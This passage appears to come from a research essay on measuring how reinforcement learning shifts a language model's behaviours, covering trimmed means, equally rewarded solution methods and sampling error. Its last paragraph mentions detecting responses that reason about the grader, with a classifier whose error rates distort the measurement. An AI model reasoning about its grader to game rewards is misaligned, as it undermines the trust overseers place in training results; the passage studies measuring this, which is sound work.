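The interquartile mean, a common statistical remedy, would be misleading here. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of runs before averaging, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In the earlier example, chance took a behaviour from 80% to 100% in four runs and to zero in the fifth. Trimming would remove the run that ended at zero and give an average of 100%, which would look like strong drift toward the common behaviour.

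### Two behaviours with the same reward

An algorithm could pass the coin-flip test and still let one correct solution method displace another under real rewards. This happened in the earlier softmax example, where the ratio of algebra to enumeration rose from 6:1 to 33:1. The coin-flip test cannot reveal this effect because no answer consistently gets a low reward when rewards are random.

The second test therefore needs a real checker and two behaviours that earn the same reward. Arithmetic puzzles with several valid solutions work because the checker accepts any of them and wrong solutions compete with them directly. The researcher would pick two valid solutions to each puzzle, record how often the untrained model gives each, and track the ratio of the two frequencies as accuracy improves.

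The choice between a fraction and a decimal in the final answer would be a poor substitute. The solution is already right or wrong by then, so the reward does not depend on the choice, and the average on-policy update to it is zero. A choice between broad methods, such as algebra and enumeration, is more realistic, but one method may become more accurate than the other during training. The researcher would have to track the success rate of each and stop treating them as equally rewarded once the rates differ.

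Most of the sampling error comes from the count of the rarer solution. Suppose the two solutions appear 300 and 50 times in 500 responses before training. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is $\sqrt{1/300+1/50}\approx0.15$. At a ratio of 33:1, the rarer solution would appear only about 15 times, and the standard error would be about 0.27. A change from 6:1 to 33:1 raises the logarithm by 1.7, or about 5.5 times the combined standard error, so 500 responses would be enough to detect the change in one run. Testing whether the algorithm produces it consistently would again take several seeds.

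Behaviours relevant to safety are harder to count than code or puzzle solutions. A researcher would probably need another model to identify responses that contain reasoning about the grader. Suppose this classifier catches 80% of these responses and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If the true frequency fell from 10% to 3%, the measured frequency would fall from 10.7% to 5.3%. The behaviour would have become less than a third as common but would appear to have halved. The researcher should therefore measure the classifier's error rates on hand-labelled responses from both before and after training.
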